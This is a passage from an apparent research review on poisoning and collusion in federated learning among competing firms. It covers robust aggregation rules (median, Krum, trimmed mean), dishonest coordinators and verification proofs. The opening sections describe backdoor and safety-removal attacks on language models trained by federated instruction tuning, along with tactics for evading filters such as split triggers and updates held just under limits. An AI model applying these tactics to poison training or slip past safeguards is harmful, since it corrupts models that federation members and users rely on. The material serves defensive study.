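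In the *FedGraph* experiments, a lone attacker with a tenth of the weight succeeded with trigger words only 10% of the time, averaged over five types of trigger. Three types never worked, and the best, which needed three words in the same prompt, worked 37% of the time. With two attackers, that figure fell to 24%, so the individual results are noisy. An attacker that can try again might be satisfied with a backdoor that works one time in three.

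Enlarging the update did not help the attackers much either. When they doubled it, the model broke down and produced repetitive nonsense such as "2024 2024". In theory, one contributor among ten must enlarge its update tenfold to replace the model. But enlarging an update multiplies everything in it, and a fine-tuned language model seems to tolerate far less enlargement than that.

Tao and colleagues tried four combinations of training data. With two attackers, the safety score fell by more than 40 points in all four, while a score for usefulness on ordinary questions changed by less than half a point. Firms that tested only usefulness would have missed the loss of safety.

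The difference probably comes from what the honest contributors' data teach the model. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) report in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that such an attack can reduce a model's safety rate by 70%. They explain that answering a harmful request in detail is much like answering a normal one in detail. The attackers' updates therefore point in nearly the same direction as the honest ones. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the honest contributors trained on ordinary conversations, which do little to teach refusal. A trigger word, by contrast, requires the model to learn something that nobody else's data support.

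Tao and colleagues' setting also differs from a federation like A to E because they drew only three of the ten contributors for each round. About half the rounds had no attacker, and in the other half the attackers had at least a third of the weight. E would have a fifth of the weight in every round. It is hard to tell without a test which of these arrangements does more harm.

### Two firms with different columns

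A vertical federation has no averaging step to dilute a dishonest party's influence. In the simplest kind, for example, a bank and a retailer each compute a partial score from their own data about a customer, and the model adds the two scores to reach a decision.

Suppose the bank adds its own score for a customer to the retailer's and approves a loan if the total is above zero. A heavily indebted customer gets −3 from the bank's data. The retailer's scores normally lie between −1 and +1, so the customer should be refused. If the retailer sends +5, the total is +2 and the loan goes through despite the bank's score. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists such inputs as "adversarial dominating inputs".

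Firms A to E each run the finished model on their own, so E can influence it only during training. The retailer takes part in every prediction, so it can behave honestly throughout training and cheat on a single customer later. The bank could reject any partial score outside the normal range, but the retailer could still move a total by up to 2 points, enough to change close decisions. A tighter limit would waste the retailer's information when shopping habits do predict more than income.

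### Policy, intruder or mistake

Firm E may send a bad update because its management ordered it, an employee or an outside intruder planted it, or somebody prepared the data wrongly. Averaging gives the update the same weight in all three cases.

A firm that cheats as a matter of policy controls its software, its declared record count and its share of the test data, so it can use every method described above. But it also has to use the resulting model, which gives it a reason to prefer mild exaggeration to sabotage, and several of its staff would have to know about the cheating.

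A rogue employee may have access only to some training records, and so be unable to enlarge an update or change a record count. But an employee doesn't need a good model. Somebody in E's fraud department could plant a backdoor that lets certain payments through. E would lose money along with its competitors, so it would want to find the culprit.

A mistake can distort the shared model as much as a deliberate attack. Suppose the five firms train a simple model to predict payment amounts, and E exports its amounts in cents while the others use euros. E's target values are then a hundred times too large, its updates grow roughly in proportion, and a plain average gives those updates a weight of one fifth. An error this large is at least easy to spot.

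Most of the experiments above simulate deliberate attacks. Alipour and Amiri's dictator has to change how a contributor calculates its updates in every round, which could be a firm's policy or the work of an intruder with lasting control of its systems. The attacks on language-model safety need only bad training examples, so one employee with access to the data could carry them out. Wu and colleagues describe a dishonest contributor, but a firm that accidentally counted its records three times would cause the same loss of accuracy.

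Only Zhao and colleagues studied contributors who were all honest. The contributors trained on outside data, such as public collections of conversations, into which an attacker had slipped false examples. One affected contributor in ten had almost no effect, as in the table, but with four the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time. Spreading the false examples evenly over all ten contributors was more effective. When 2% of each contributor's data were false, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, with half as many false examples in total as when four contributors were affected. If firms A to E all buy the same data set from one supplier, somebody who tampers with it can reach all five without breaking into any of them.

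## What changes when several contributors collude?

If firms D and E secretly collude, they hold 40% of the weight in every round, and each can send a less conspicuous update than a firm cheating alone. In the earlier example, E had to send an update of 4.50 to move a parameter from 1.00 to 2.00. If D helps instead of sending its honest +0.15, firms A, B and C add 0.07, and D and E have to supply the remaining 0.93 with a combined weight of 0.4, so each sends about 2.33. If C joins too, the three send 1.57 each.

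Those updates are still far larger than the honest ones, which ranged from 0.00 to +0.20, so a limit on size would catch them. But colluding firms have more combined weight in the average, which helps them even if they stay within the limit. If the coordinator caps every update at 0.20, one firm can move the parameter by 0.04 per round, two firms by 0.08 and three by 0.12. Most filters also assume that attackers are a minority, so they may fail when three of the five firms collude.

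### How partners can help each other

Colluding firms can also make each other's updates look normal. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes the usual coordinated attack, in which one attacker works out a false update that stays close to the range of honest ones and passes it to the others, who all send the same or a very similar update. If E alone sends +0.60 while the other four send between +0.05 and +0.20, E stands out. If D and E both send +0.60, the coordinator sees one group of three similar updates and another of two, as it would if D and E were honest banks with many farmers among their customers.

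Colluding contributors can, however, expose themselves by sending updates that are too similar. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reviews FoolsGold, a defence that treats contributors with very similar updates as attackers.

Partners can divide a backdoor between them. In the earlier example, E trained the shared fraud model to approve payments with a certain rare combination of amount and merchant code. D could instead supply false examples with only the amount, and E false examples with only the merchant code, so that neither firm's data contain the full trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite experiments in which colluding contributors split a trigger to make their updates less noticeable. In *ADCA* (2026), the attackers learn during training how best to combine their own updates, without knowing the honest contributors' updates or how the coordinator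 combines everyone's updates.

Alipour and Amiri also mention the tactic of alternating between honest and false updates to build up a good record. Two firms could take turns sending the false ones.

The most useful partner is the coordinator, because it controls the combination itself.

### Two firms that share their noise

Collusion also changes the sabotage game in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023). When one firm cheated alone, only that firm could subtract the noise it had added from the average. E needed noise with a variance of 20 to raise the other four firms' error from 0.2 back to 1, the error of a firm working alone.

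Suppose D and E agree on the same random noise and both add it. If each copy has variance v, the average contains noise with variance (2/5)² · v, or 4v/25, because the two copies reinforce each other. When v is 5, this raises the error of A, B and C from 0.2 to 1. D and E know the noise, so they subtract it and still have an error of 0.2. If m of the five firms collude, each needs to add noise with variance 20/m² to raise the other firms' error to 1.

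| Firms sharing the noise | Variance each needs to remove the outsiders' gain | Typical size of the noise, compared with the error in an honest message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 5 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.1 times |

These figures are calculated from the model. Dorner and colleagues do not report them, since they assume that each firm's noise is independent of the others'. Independent noise would serve D and E less well, because each would need a variance of 10 and would also suffer from the other's noise, with an error of 0.6.

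So the pact lets D and E do the same damage to A, B and C with noise about half the size, but it harms one rival fewer. In this model, a firm's reward rises with the average error of all the other firms, including its partner. E's reward therefore rises by 0.6 under the pact, compared with 0.8 if it had harmed all four other firms alone.

### Would the partners keep their word?

E could have both by adding its own secret noise to the shared noise. D cannot subtract the secret noise because it does not know about it. Secret noise with a variance of 20 would raise D's error to 1 and increase E's reward by another 0.8. D has the same temptation, so with no limit on the noise and no penalty for it, neither firm has any reason to trust the other.

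A limit on the noise, which restrains a firm cheating alone, also makes the pact more stable by removing the main reason for the two colluding firms to betray each other. Suppose the federation would notice any message whose noise has a variance above 5. E can no longer add secret noise on top of the shared noise and can only replace shared noise with secret noise. If it replaces all of it, the two firms' noises stop reinforcing each other, and A, B, C and D all end up with an error of 0.6. E's reward then rises by only 0.4, compared with 0.6 under the pact. Any mixture of shared and secret noise also earns it less than 0.6, so in this example E does best by keeping to the pact.

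Charges for disagreement, the remedy that Dorner and colleagues propose, have a different effect. With five firms, a lone firm no longer profits from cheating once the charge rate C exceeds 1/15. Two colluding firms pull the average towards themselves, which lowers their charges, and each receives part of what the other pays. By the same formulas, their collusion stays profitable until C reaches 0.8, twelve times as high. The honest firm with unusual customers would pay 0.24 when C is 0.1 and 1.92 when C is 0.8, and the higher charge is far more than it gains in accuracy by joining.

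Lower charges might still break up the pact, even though it benefits both firms. Once C is above about 0.13, each partner does better by sending less noise than it promised, which leaves the other further from the average and paying more. This applies to a single round. Over hundreds of rounds, a firm that expects to need its partner again has more reason to keep its promise, at least until the last few rounds.

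Alipour and Amiri tested a betrayal of this kind with their "dictator clients", which erase the other contributors' work from the shared model. Two of five contributors acted as joint dictators and showed each other their true updates in every round. One of them secretly kept track of the model it would have had by training alone. In round 10 it sent a single false update that removed its partner's contribution as well, and the model immediately became much worse on the partner's data. That update had to make up for all the earlier rounds at once, so a limit on the size of updates would probably have weakened it. Firms might also refuse such an alliance, because the partners have to show each other the updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

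The accuracy figures show why a dictator might want to get rid of its allies. The table tracks the contributor that held images from the second of five pairs of classes.

| Who erases the others' contributions | Accuracy on this contributor's handwritten digits | Accuracy on its small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79% | 13% |
| This contributor alone | 94% | 65% |
| This contributor and one ally | 88% | 35% |
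| This contributor and two allies | 85% | 18% |

The model scored 0% on the images of everyone outside the alliance. But each contributor had different classes, so an ally's data only competed with its own for the model's capacity. If firms D and E instead both hold card payment data, D's data improves E's model, so E has less to gain from excluding D.

The number of allies mattered more when the coordinator limited the size of updates. The limit stopped a lone dictator but only weakened a pair. On the digits, the model still scored 65% and 51% on the two allies' images and at most 11% on anybody else's. With three allies and the limit in place, the model scored between 52% and 87% on the allies' images.

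### Attackers with and without coordination

Three attackers have more combined weight in the shared model than one, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of coordination. The number of attackers has to stay the same. Mouri and colleagues compared their own attack, in which the attackers never communicate, with several older attacks in which they pool what they know. In one test, 50 contributors, ten of them attackers, trained a model to sort small photographs into ten classes. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost to each kind of attack. The middle column of losses shows the most damaging of three coordinated attacks.

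| How the coordinator combines updates | Accuracy without attack | Loss: no communication | Loss: coordinated | Loss: coordinated, and the attackers know the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 20.5 | 34.6 |
| Average without the extremes | 80.4% | 51.2 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Average of the updates closest together | 81.6% | 21.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 |

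A loss of 76.5 points leaves the model at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Attackers that did not communicate usually did at least as much damage as coordinated ones, except where the coordinated ones knew the rule. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this does not show that coordination is useless. A cleaner test would run the same attack with and without communication.

The attackers in this test were also less independent than they sound. Mouri and colleagues imagine one piece of malware on many devices, so every copy has the same goal and calculates its false update by the same formula. Each copy uses the successive shared models, which every contributor receives anyway, to judge how far it can go. For firms, the equivalent would be a single conversation before training starts, in which D and E agree on what each will do. If they never mentioned it again, an investigator who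 looked for messages between them during training would find none.

The results for uncoordinated backdoor attacks are less clear. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) reports that attackers with separate backdoors interfere with each other under each of three attack methods. But *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) found that independent attackers, each with its own trigger and target answer, could all plant backdoors without harming the model's ordinary performance. According to *Infighting in the Dark*, that paper observed the same conflict but did not explain it. If D and E each wanted their own backdoor, they would probably both benefit from agreeing on triggers that don't conflict.

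### A dishonest coordinator

A coordinator can cheat without a false update, because the contributors do not see each other's updates and cannot check the coordinator's sums. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, consider a cross-silo federation in which the coordinator can leave out, reweight or replace updates, tamper with the scores it uses to filter them, or report a result that does not follow from them.

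Suppose firm A coordinates the federation and leaves out B's update of +0.20 in the earlier round. The average of the other four updates is 0.075, so the parameter moves to 1.075 instead of 1.10. B cannot tell from the new value that its update was left out. If A does this in every round, B still does its share of the training but gets a model fitted to the other firms' customers.

The coordinator can also send different models to different firms. With A's help, E could keep a clean model over many rounds while the others' models got worse. A could even run the whole training honestly and add a backdoor only to the final copies it sends to B, C and D. These firms could catch A by comparing their copies, which takes little effort, but they would have to think of doing so. Comparing copies would not reveal a backdoor that was in all five.

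Even if A calculates every average correctly, it can help E by showing it the other firms' updates before E sends its own. E would then know exactly what to send to bring the average to a given value.

Many studies of poisoning do not consider a dishonest coordinator. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), for example, assumes that the coordinator is honest and does not collude, on the grounds that a service provider wants its model to be useful. That assumption is fair for a company like Apheris, whose business depends on satisfied members, but weaker for the consortia that Kuo and colleagues heard about, where the coordinator was usually the leading member. A leading member wants a good model for itself, but it can get one while leaving its competitors with a worse one.

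Cryptography can prevent some of this. In the system that Lesaignoux and colleagues built, each contributor publishes a commitment, a sealed record of its update that it cannot change later. The coordinator must then publish a proof that it filtered and averaged exactly the committed updates by the agreed rule. Any member or outside auditor can check the proof without seeing the updates. In their tests, the system lost less than 4% accuracy on average under poisoning, and the proofs could be produced and checked within minutes. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) and *EIFL* (2026) also hide the updates from the coordinator, while still letting contributors check the total. *PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the coordinator's job between two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest.

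The proofs cover only how the updates are combined, not whether they are true, so D and E could still send false ones. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' system the coordinator also sees every update, and they say that their privacy guarantee does not cover contributors that collude with the coordinator. The proofs are designed not to reveal which updates the filter rejected, because an attacker could use that information to stay just inside the threshold, but a dishonest coordinator could tell E anyway.

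### Is collusion between firms realistic?

Mouri and colleagues argue that coordinated poisoning is impractical and, among organisations, "not a realistic threat". They say an attacker needs about 20% of contributors. Among a million phones, that means 200,000 devices that must communicate without anyone noticing. Among organisations, they argue, an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks, and the coordinated behaviour would be easy to detect.

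In a small federation, a single firm can reach the supposed 20% threshold without recruiting anyone. One firm is 20% of a five-firm federation. Each of the four companies in AISB Bind has more than 20% if their weights are equal, and in MELLODDY two of the ten would have been enough. Attacks can also succeed with less than 20%. Mouri and colleagues' own attack got past five of the defences they tested on handwritten digits when only 5% of the contributors were malicious. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), an attacker that knew everything about the federation needed between one and four contributors out of 20 to beat any single defence, though combinations of defences held against eight.

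Shejwalkar and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in 2021. Three of their conclusions concern firms:

- An attacker who wants to send false updates would have to break into a large company, such as a bank, and stay inside its systems throughout training. They consider this impractical because such companies have professionally maintained software and are bound by contract.
- A firm might also take part willingly, but this would need strong incentives, probably financial. Several firms would have to risk a breach of contract by colluding, or one would have to risk criminal liability by hacking.
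- False training data had no effect on the shared model, even with a plain average.

They tested only the last of these, in a simulation where the firms were honest but some of their customers supplied false data. In the 50-firm set-up they describe, a single firm would have a weight of 2% even if all the bad customers belonged to it. In a federation of five, it would have 20%. They also studied only attacks that make the model worse in general, not backdoors.

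According to their paper, a company has a motive to attack because it can gain an advantage by making a competitor's model slightly less accurate, for example by cutting its accuracy from 85% to around 80%. The victim may never notice, because it doesn't know that 85% was possible. In a federation of competitors the attacker can be a member, whereas with phones, where the paper's evidence is strongest, it has to be an outsider.

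Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that a plain average is safe enough, and their results support them, at least for an attacker that already controls a fifth of the contributors. But they agree that collusion is impractical, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues. The earlier paper is less clear on this, since its main objection is the cost of taking over the contributors, and it assumes that attackers who have done so can exchange data and updates. Other recent work allows for collusion between organisations. Lesaignoux and colleagues allow up to half the contributors in a cross-silo federation to be dishonest and to coordinate, and *PRoVeFL*, which is aimed at hospitals and banks, lets any number of them collude with a dishonest server. These are cautious assumptions for designing a defence, not evidence that firms collude.

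Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate break-ins at several firms from agreements between them. The sceptics are convincing about break-ins. An outsider who wanted 40% of the weight among firms A to E would have to get into two companies, stay there for weeks and avoid the security staff of both. The exception is an attack on software that all the firms share. Mouri and colleagues list tampered software updates among the ways to infect many phones, and the members of a federation usually run the same training program. An attacker who altered that program would reach all five firms through one supplier.

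D and E could collude without breaking into anything, because they already control their own systems, data and record counts, and a few people at each firm would be enough to carry out a plan. Shejwalkar and colleagues' objections about software and security therefore do not apply to them. They would still risk being caught in a breach of contract and very likely of competition law, and each would have to trust a rival that could betray the pact. Two members with the same owner would not have that trust problem. If D bought E halfway through a project, one management would control 40% of the weight without any secret agreement.

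There is too little experience with cross-silo learning to settle whether firms collude in practice. Kuo and colleagues found that few organisations had adopted it by 2025, and one of their interviewees, who worked on a platform for it, did not yet see many large-scale successes. With so few federations of competitors in operation, a lack of reported collusion would be weak evidence that firms don't collude, especially since victims would have nothing obvious to report if the shared model were a few points worse than it should be.

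## Can the coordinator filter out bad updates when there are only five or ten?

One false update of the right size can move a plain average anywhere, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. To limit a dishonest firm's influence, the coordinator has to compare the updates before combining them and give less weight to those far from the rest. Researchers call this robust aggregation and call the attackers Byzantine contributors, meaning that they may send anything. Robust aggregation requires the coordinator to see each firm's update, so it conflicts with secure aggregation.

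### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the proposed changes to each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of firms is even.

To use the trimmed mean, the coordinator first chooses f, the number of dishonest firms it wants to withstand. For each parameter, it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. With four firms and f = 1, or five firms and f = 2, the result is the same as the median.

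Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates:

1. The coordinator measures the distance between every two updates, over all their parameters.
2. For each update it finds the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of firms, and adds up the squared distances to them. The sum is the update's score.
3. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model. The coordinator discards the others for that round.

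Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding firms could otherwise get a bad update chosen. If the coordinator chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it would always choose the one nearest the average. Suppose A, B and C honestly send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for some parameter, while D and E collude and send 36.9 and 10. The average is 10, so the coordinator would choose E's update.

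The median and the trimmed mean work only if fewer than half the firms are dishonest, which means at most two in five or four in ten. Krum's proof requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so it covers one dishonest firm in five, three in ten and none in four. The proof needs each update to have at least one honest neighbour, and up to f of its neighbours may be dishonest. If five firms set f to 2, each update has only one neighbour. Two dishonest firms can then send identical false updates, which both score zero, and the coordinator adopts one of them whatever it contains.

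### One parameter, five firms

Suppose in another round A, B and C send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. D, which is also honest but has unusual customers, sends 3.0. E is dishonest and sends 2.9. The coordinator wants 1.525, the average of the four honest updates. The last column shows what would happen if E sent 50 instead.

| Rule (f = 1) | How the coordinator gets the result | Result | Distance from 1.525 | Result if E sends 50 |
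|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.0 / 5 | 1.80 | 0.275 too high | 11.22 |
| Trimmed mean | drops 0.9 and 3.0, averages the rest | 1.70 | 0.175 too high | 1.73 |
| Median | takes the middle value | 1.20 | 0.325 too low | 1.20 |
| Krum | takes B's update | 1.00 | 0.525 too low | 1.00 |

Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. B's score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the lowest of the five. A scores 0.10, C 0.13, E 2.90 and D 3.25.

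All three robust rules keep the result close to the honest average when E sends 50. But when E sends 2.9, the plain average is closer to the honest average than the median or Krum's result. E's false update is then close to D's true one, so the main effect of the median and Krum is to ignore D's update.

When the coordinator ignores a firm, the federation also loses that firm's data. Expelling E would remove 200,000 records, a fifth of the total, and expelling D as well would bring the loss to two fifths. Krum uses only one firm's update in each round. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that rules like Krum discard a fixed number of contributors whether or not any of them is malicious.

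### Is it a cheat or an unusual firm?

The coordinator cannot tell from the five numbers that E is lying. If E were honest and A's 0.9 were the false update, the honest average would be 2.025 instead of 1.525, but the coordinator would see the same numbers and compute the same result. That result must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, however much computation the coordinator uses.

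*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes this argument in general terms. An update that looks "weird" may come from an attacker, in which case the coordinator should ignore it, or from a contributor with rare data, in which case it may be especially valuable. The paper also describes an attack that leaves nothing to filter out, in which the dishonest contributors copy an honest one's updates. In a test on handwritten digits, five of 25 contributors did this, and the honest contributors held different digits. The plain average gave a model that was 93% accurate, but the median gave 64% and Krum 37%. The median and Krum favour typical updates, and the copies made one honest contributor's updates look typical.

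The rules can also fail without an attacker. Suppose three firms want a parameter to fall by 1 and two want it to rise by 1. The average is −0.2, but the median is −1, the same as if the two firms had not taken part. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained a model on 20 honest contributors with different digits, some of them much rarer than others. The model reached 98.8% accuracy with the plain average, but 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median, because under those two rules it learned only the two or three most common digits.

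An unusual honest firm also makes collusion easier. If C joins E and both send 2.9 while D honestly sends 3.0, the three high values form a majority, and both the median and Krum give 2.9. The median still meets its formal guarantee, since 2.9 lies between the lowest and highest honest values, but the average of the three honest firms is only 1.63.

### How large the unavoidable error is

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi turned this into a lower limit on the error of any method. Let δ be the share of dishonest contributors. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between the honest contributors' gradients and their common average, where a gradient is the direction and size of the correction that a contributor's data call for. For any training method, there are cases in which

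error of the final model ≥ constant · δ · ζ² / μ

where μ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The limit does not shrink with longer training. It is zero if nobody is dishonest or if all the honest firms have the same kind of data.

In the worked example, the squared distances from 1.525 average 0.74. If D's customers were ordinary and it sent 1.1, that average would be 0.0125, so D's unusual customers make the limit on this parameter about 59 times as high. The number of firms also matters, because one dishonest firm in five gives a δ of 0.2, 200 times the δ for one phone in a thousand.

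Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found this measure of disagreement too simple, because honest contributors often disagree more when the model is still far from good. They allow the disagreement to be as large as

G² + B² · (size of the honest average gradient)²

G² is the disagreement that remains even at the best model for all the honest firms together, and B² sets how much it grows further away. They prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

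f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that, below this share, the error can still be at least

(1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f) · G²

If B is zero, the limit is the usual one half. A group of five firms can withstand one dishonest member only if B² is below 3, and two only if B² is below 0.5. The table gives the factor that multiplies G² / 8μ.

| Firms | Dishonest firms | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
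| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.00 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A federation cannot easily tell which row and column apply to it, because G and B depend on data that no one can see in one place. Allouah and colleagues only estimated G and B roughly in their experiments.

They also tested how large a share of dishonest contributors real rules can withstand. Ten honest contributors each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine dishonest ones reversed the direction of their updates. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a related rule all failed once more than a quarter of the contributors were dishonest. The data split was extreme, but two dishonest firms in five would be well above that threshold, and one in four would be exactly at it.

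Some rules have weaker guarantees than the best possible. The squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates, where κ depends on the rule. For five firms and one cheat, the best possible κ is 1/3. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f)), or 8, for a slightly modified Krum. That is a worst-case bound, and Krum did far better in the worked example. Allouah and colleagues recommend first replacing each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example, A, B and C then all have 1.5 and D and E both have 2.025, so the median is 1.5, very close to the honest average. But if A were the cheat, the same 1.5 would be far too low.

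One way to escape the limit is to use a model with enough parameters to fit every honest firm's data at once, which makes G zero. Near the end of training, the honest firms' updates are then all small, so a false update stands out. This may be realistic for a model as large as OpenFold3, but it is less likely to help the small models that most of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees were working on.

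### Tests with four and six contributors

Most tests of robust aggregation use 20 to 100 simulated contributors of equal size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) instead tests simple models on three sets of medical records, divided as in reality among four hospitals, six regions and six skin clinics. With four hospitals and one assumed attacker, Krum's conditions do not hold and the trimmed mean equals the median. With two attackers among four, none of the rules is valid.

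Malkani first measured how much the rules reduce performance when every contributor is honest. The scores below are out of 100. Each rule gave every contributor's update equal weight, regardless of how many records it was based on. Centred clipping shortens any update that lies more than a set distance from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and then averages the updates.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer survival, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 clinics |
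|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Krum did badly on breast cancer survival because it chose the update from the smallest region, which had 40 patients, more than four times as often as if it had chosen each region equally. The median and similar rules reduced the influence of whichever contributor's updates differed most from the rest. For heart disease this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, but for skin lesions it was the largest clinic, which holds over half of the images. The median reduced that clinic's influence to about half of an equal share.

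Malkani then had each contributor in turn attack in several ways. Under the plain average, scores fell by a mean of 9 points in both six-member federations, while the robust rules limited the loss to between 1.5 and 5.5 points. With four hospitals, the robust rules did little better than the plain average, which ended at 64.3. The median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping ended between 64.4 and 65.0.

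Much of the damage came from the missing data. Malkani separated this effect from that of the attack by training again without the attacking hospital. When Cleveland, which had 41% of the heart records, attacked, the model trained with the median lost 19.1 points because Cleveland's true records were missing. The filter had worked, and the attack itself did no measurable harm. A firm that the coordinator excludes by mistake is also harmed. With one version of the trimmed mean, leaving out the Hungarian hospital made the results on its own patients 34 points worse.

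A subtler attack did more harm with a filter than without one. The attacker sent an update one standard deviation from the honest average, within the ordinary variation between hospitals. Accuracy for the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points when the coordinator filtered updates by taking the median, but by only 0.3 points when it took the plain average.

Weighting by record count is dangerous inside these rules. A weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a contributor with more than half the weight always supplies it. The largest skin clinic, with 53% of the images, set the whole shared model even when every clinic was honest, and when it attacked, the model became little better than guessing. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their sizes truthfully, but if the five firms used a weighted median, E could claim just over 800,000 records and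 then set every parameter, with no limit on the size of its updates. Malkani recommends filtering with equal weights and applying record counts only afterwards, if at all.

Jet engines are a harder test of the same rules. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) simulates four airlines that together train a model to predict how many flights an engine has left and whether it is about to fail. Two airlines had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The table gives the typical error in flight cycles and, for the backdoor, the share of failing engines that the model classified as healthy when the attacker's chosen sensor reading was present.

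| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean or median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| One airline trains on false labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| One airline reverses its update and enlarges it tenfold | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Two airlines do so together | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| One airline plants a backdoor | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

Krum did best against the backdoor and the pair of attackers, even though four contributors are too few for its proof to apply. But its results varied widely between runs. In four runs out of five it chose the update of an airline whose model fitted reasonably well, with an error of about 19, and in the fifth it chose a poor one, with an error of about 41. This was the same under each single-airline attack on overall accuracy, because Krum rejected the attacker and chose among the honest airlines.

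The four airlines had an average error of 17.9 on the same test engines when each trained alone. Every filtered model had a higher error when attackers were trying to ruin its overall accuracy. The airlines would therefore do better with their own models, even when a filter limits the error to 24 instead of 84. With six airlines, the median partly withstood the two attackers, with an error of 37, but the trimmed mean did not.

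Mitra and colleagues also tested MELLODDY's arrangement, in which the companies share the lower part of the model and each keeps its own upper part. This handled the honest differences between airlines much better than the plain average, with an error of 15.0, but did not stop the backdoor, which worked through the shared part. Applying Krum to the shared part reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy. They warn that this protection would probably not last, because a newer attack that alters only a few layers can get past similar filters. That fits the *Hammer and Anvil* result for 20 contributors, where a few fully informed attackers could beat any single defence.

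### Comparing updates with trusted data

The coordinator could judge each update against data it trusts instead of against the other firms' updates. In *FLTrust* (2020), the coordinator collects a small, clean reference dataset and trains on it in every round, which gives it one update it knows to be honest. It weights each contributor's update by how closely its direction matches this one, ignores updates that point the opposite way, and scales all of them to the same length. In tests on six datasets, the shared model was as good as an undisturbed one even when a large share of the contributors were dishonest. Because the method doesn't need an honest majority, it would suit a federation of five.

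The reference data is hard to find. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which is about banks and hospitals, notes that a clean shared dataset is not always realistic between regulated institutions. If the firms could pool even a representative sample, they would have less need for federated learning. If each firm is asked to donate some records, E can donate false ones. If firm A is the coordinator and uses its own records, the federation will trust the firms whose customers resemble A's.

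Reference data can show that D is honest but unusual only if they include customers like D's. Drug companies could use public protein structures as reference data, but they joined the federation to learn from structures that the public archive lacks.

### Each firm tests the model itself

Known firms with their own data can check the shared model in a way that phone users cannot. Firm A could set aside 20,000 of its 200,000 records, never train on them, and use them to compare the shared model with the one it trained alone. If the shared model is right 95% of the time, chance alone would typically shift its measured accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, so A would notice a fall to 94%. A can do this without seeing anyone's update or trusting anyone's report. Malkani recommends checking each hospital's results separately, because a good average can hide one hospital that the model serves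 badly.

MELLODDY's companies made such a comparison for every assay when they chose between their own models and the federated ones, a step they called model fusion. Oldenhof and colleagues explain that the companies chose models using one set of data and measured the results on another. If a company used the same data for both, it would sometimes pick a model that had done well there by luck, and the model's score would be too high. The comparison requires every company to keep training its own models.

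However, the comparison shows A only whether the shared model beats A's own. It would not detect the mild sabotage that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, which leaves the shared model a few points worse than it could have been.

MELLODDY's last stage of training had no such check. The companies first trained on 60% of their data to choose the settings, then trained on 80% and tested on the remaining 20%. They trained the final models on all their data, which left none for testing. Oldenhof and colleagues assume that these models are better than the tested ones because they learned from more data. A company that had behaved well until then could have sent false updates in this stage with no test to reveal them. The others could still have compared the final model's predictions with those of the tested one and looked into any large differences.

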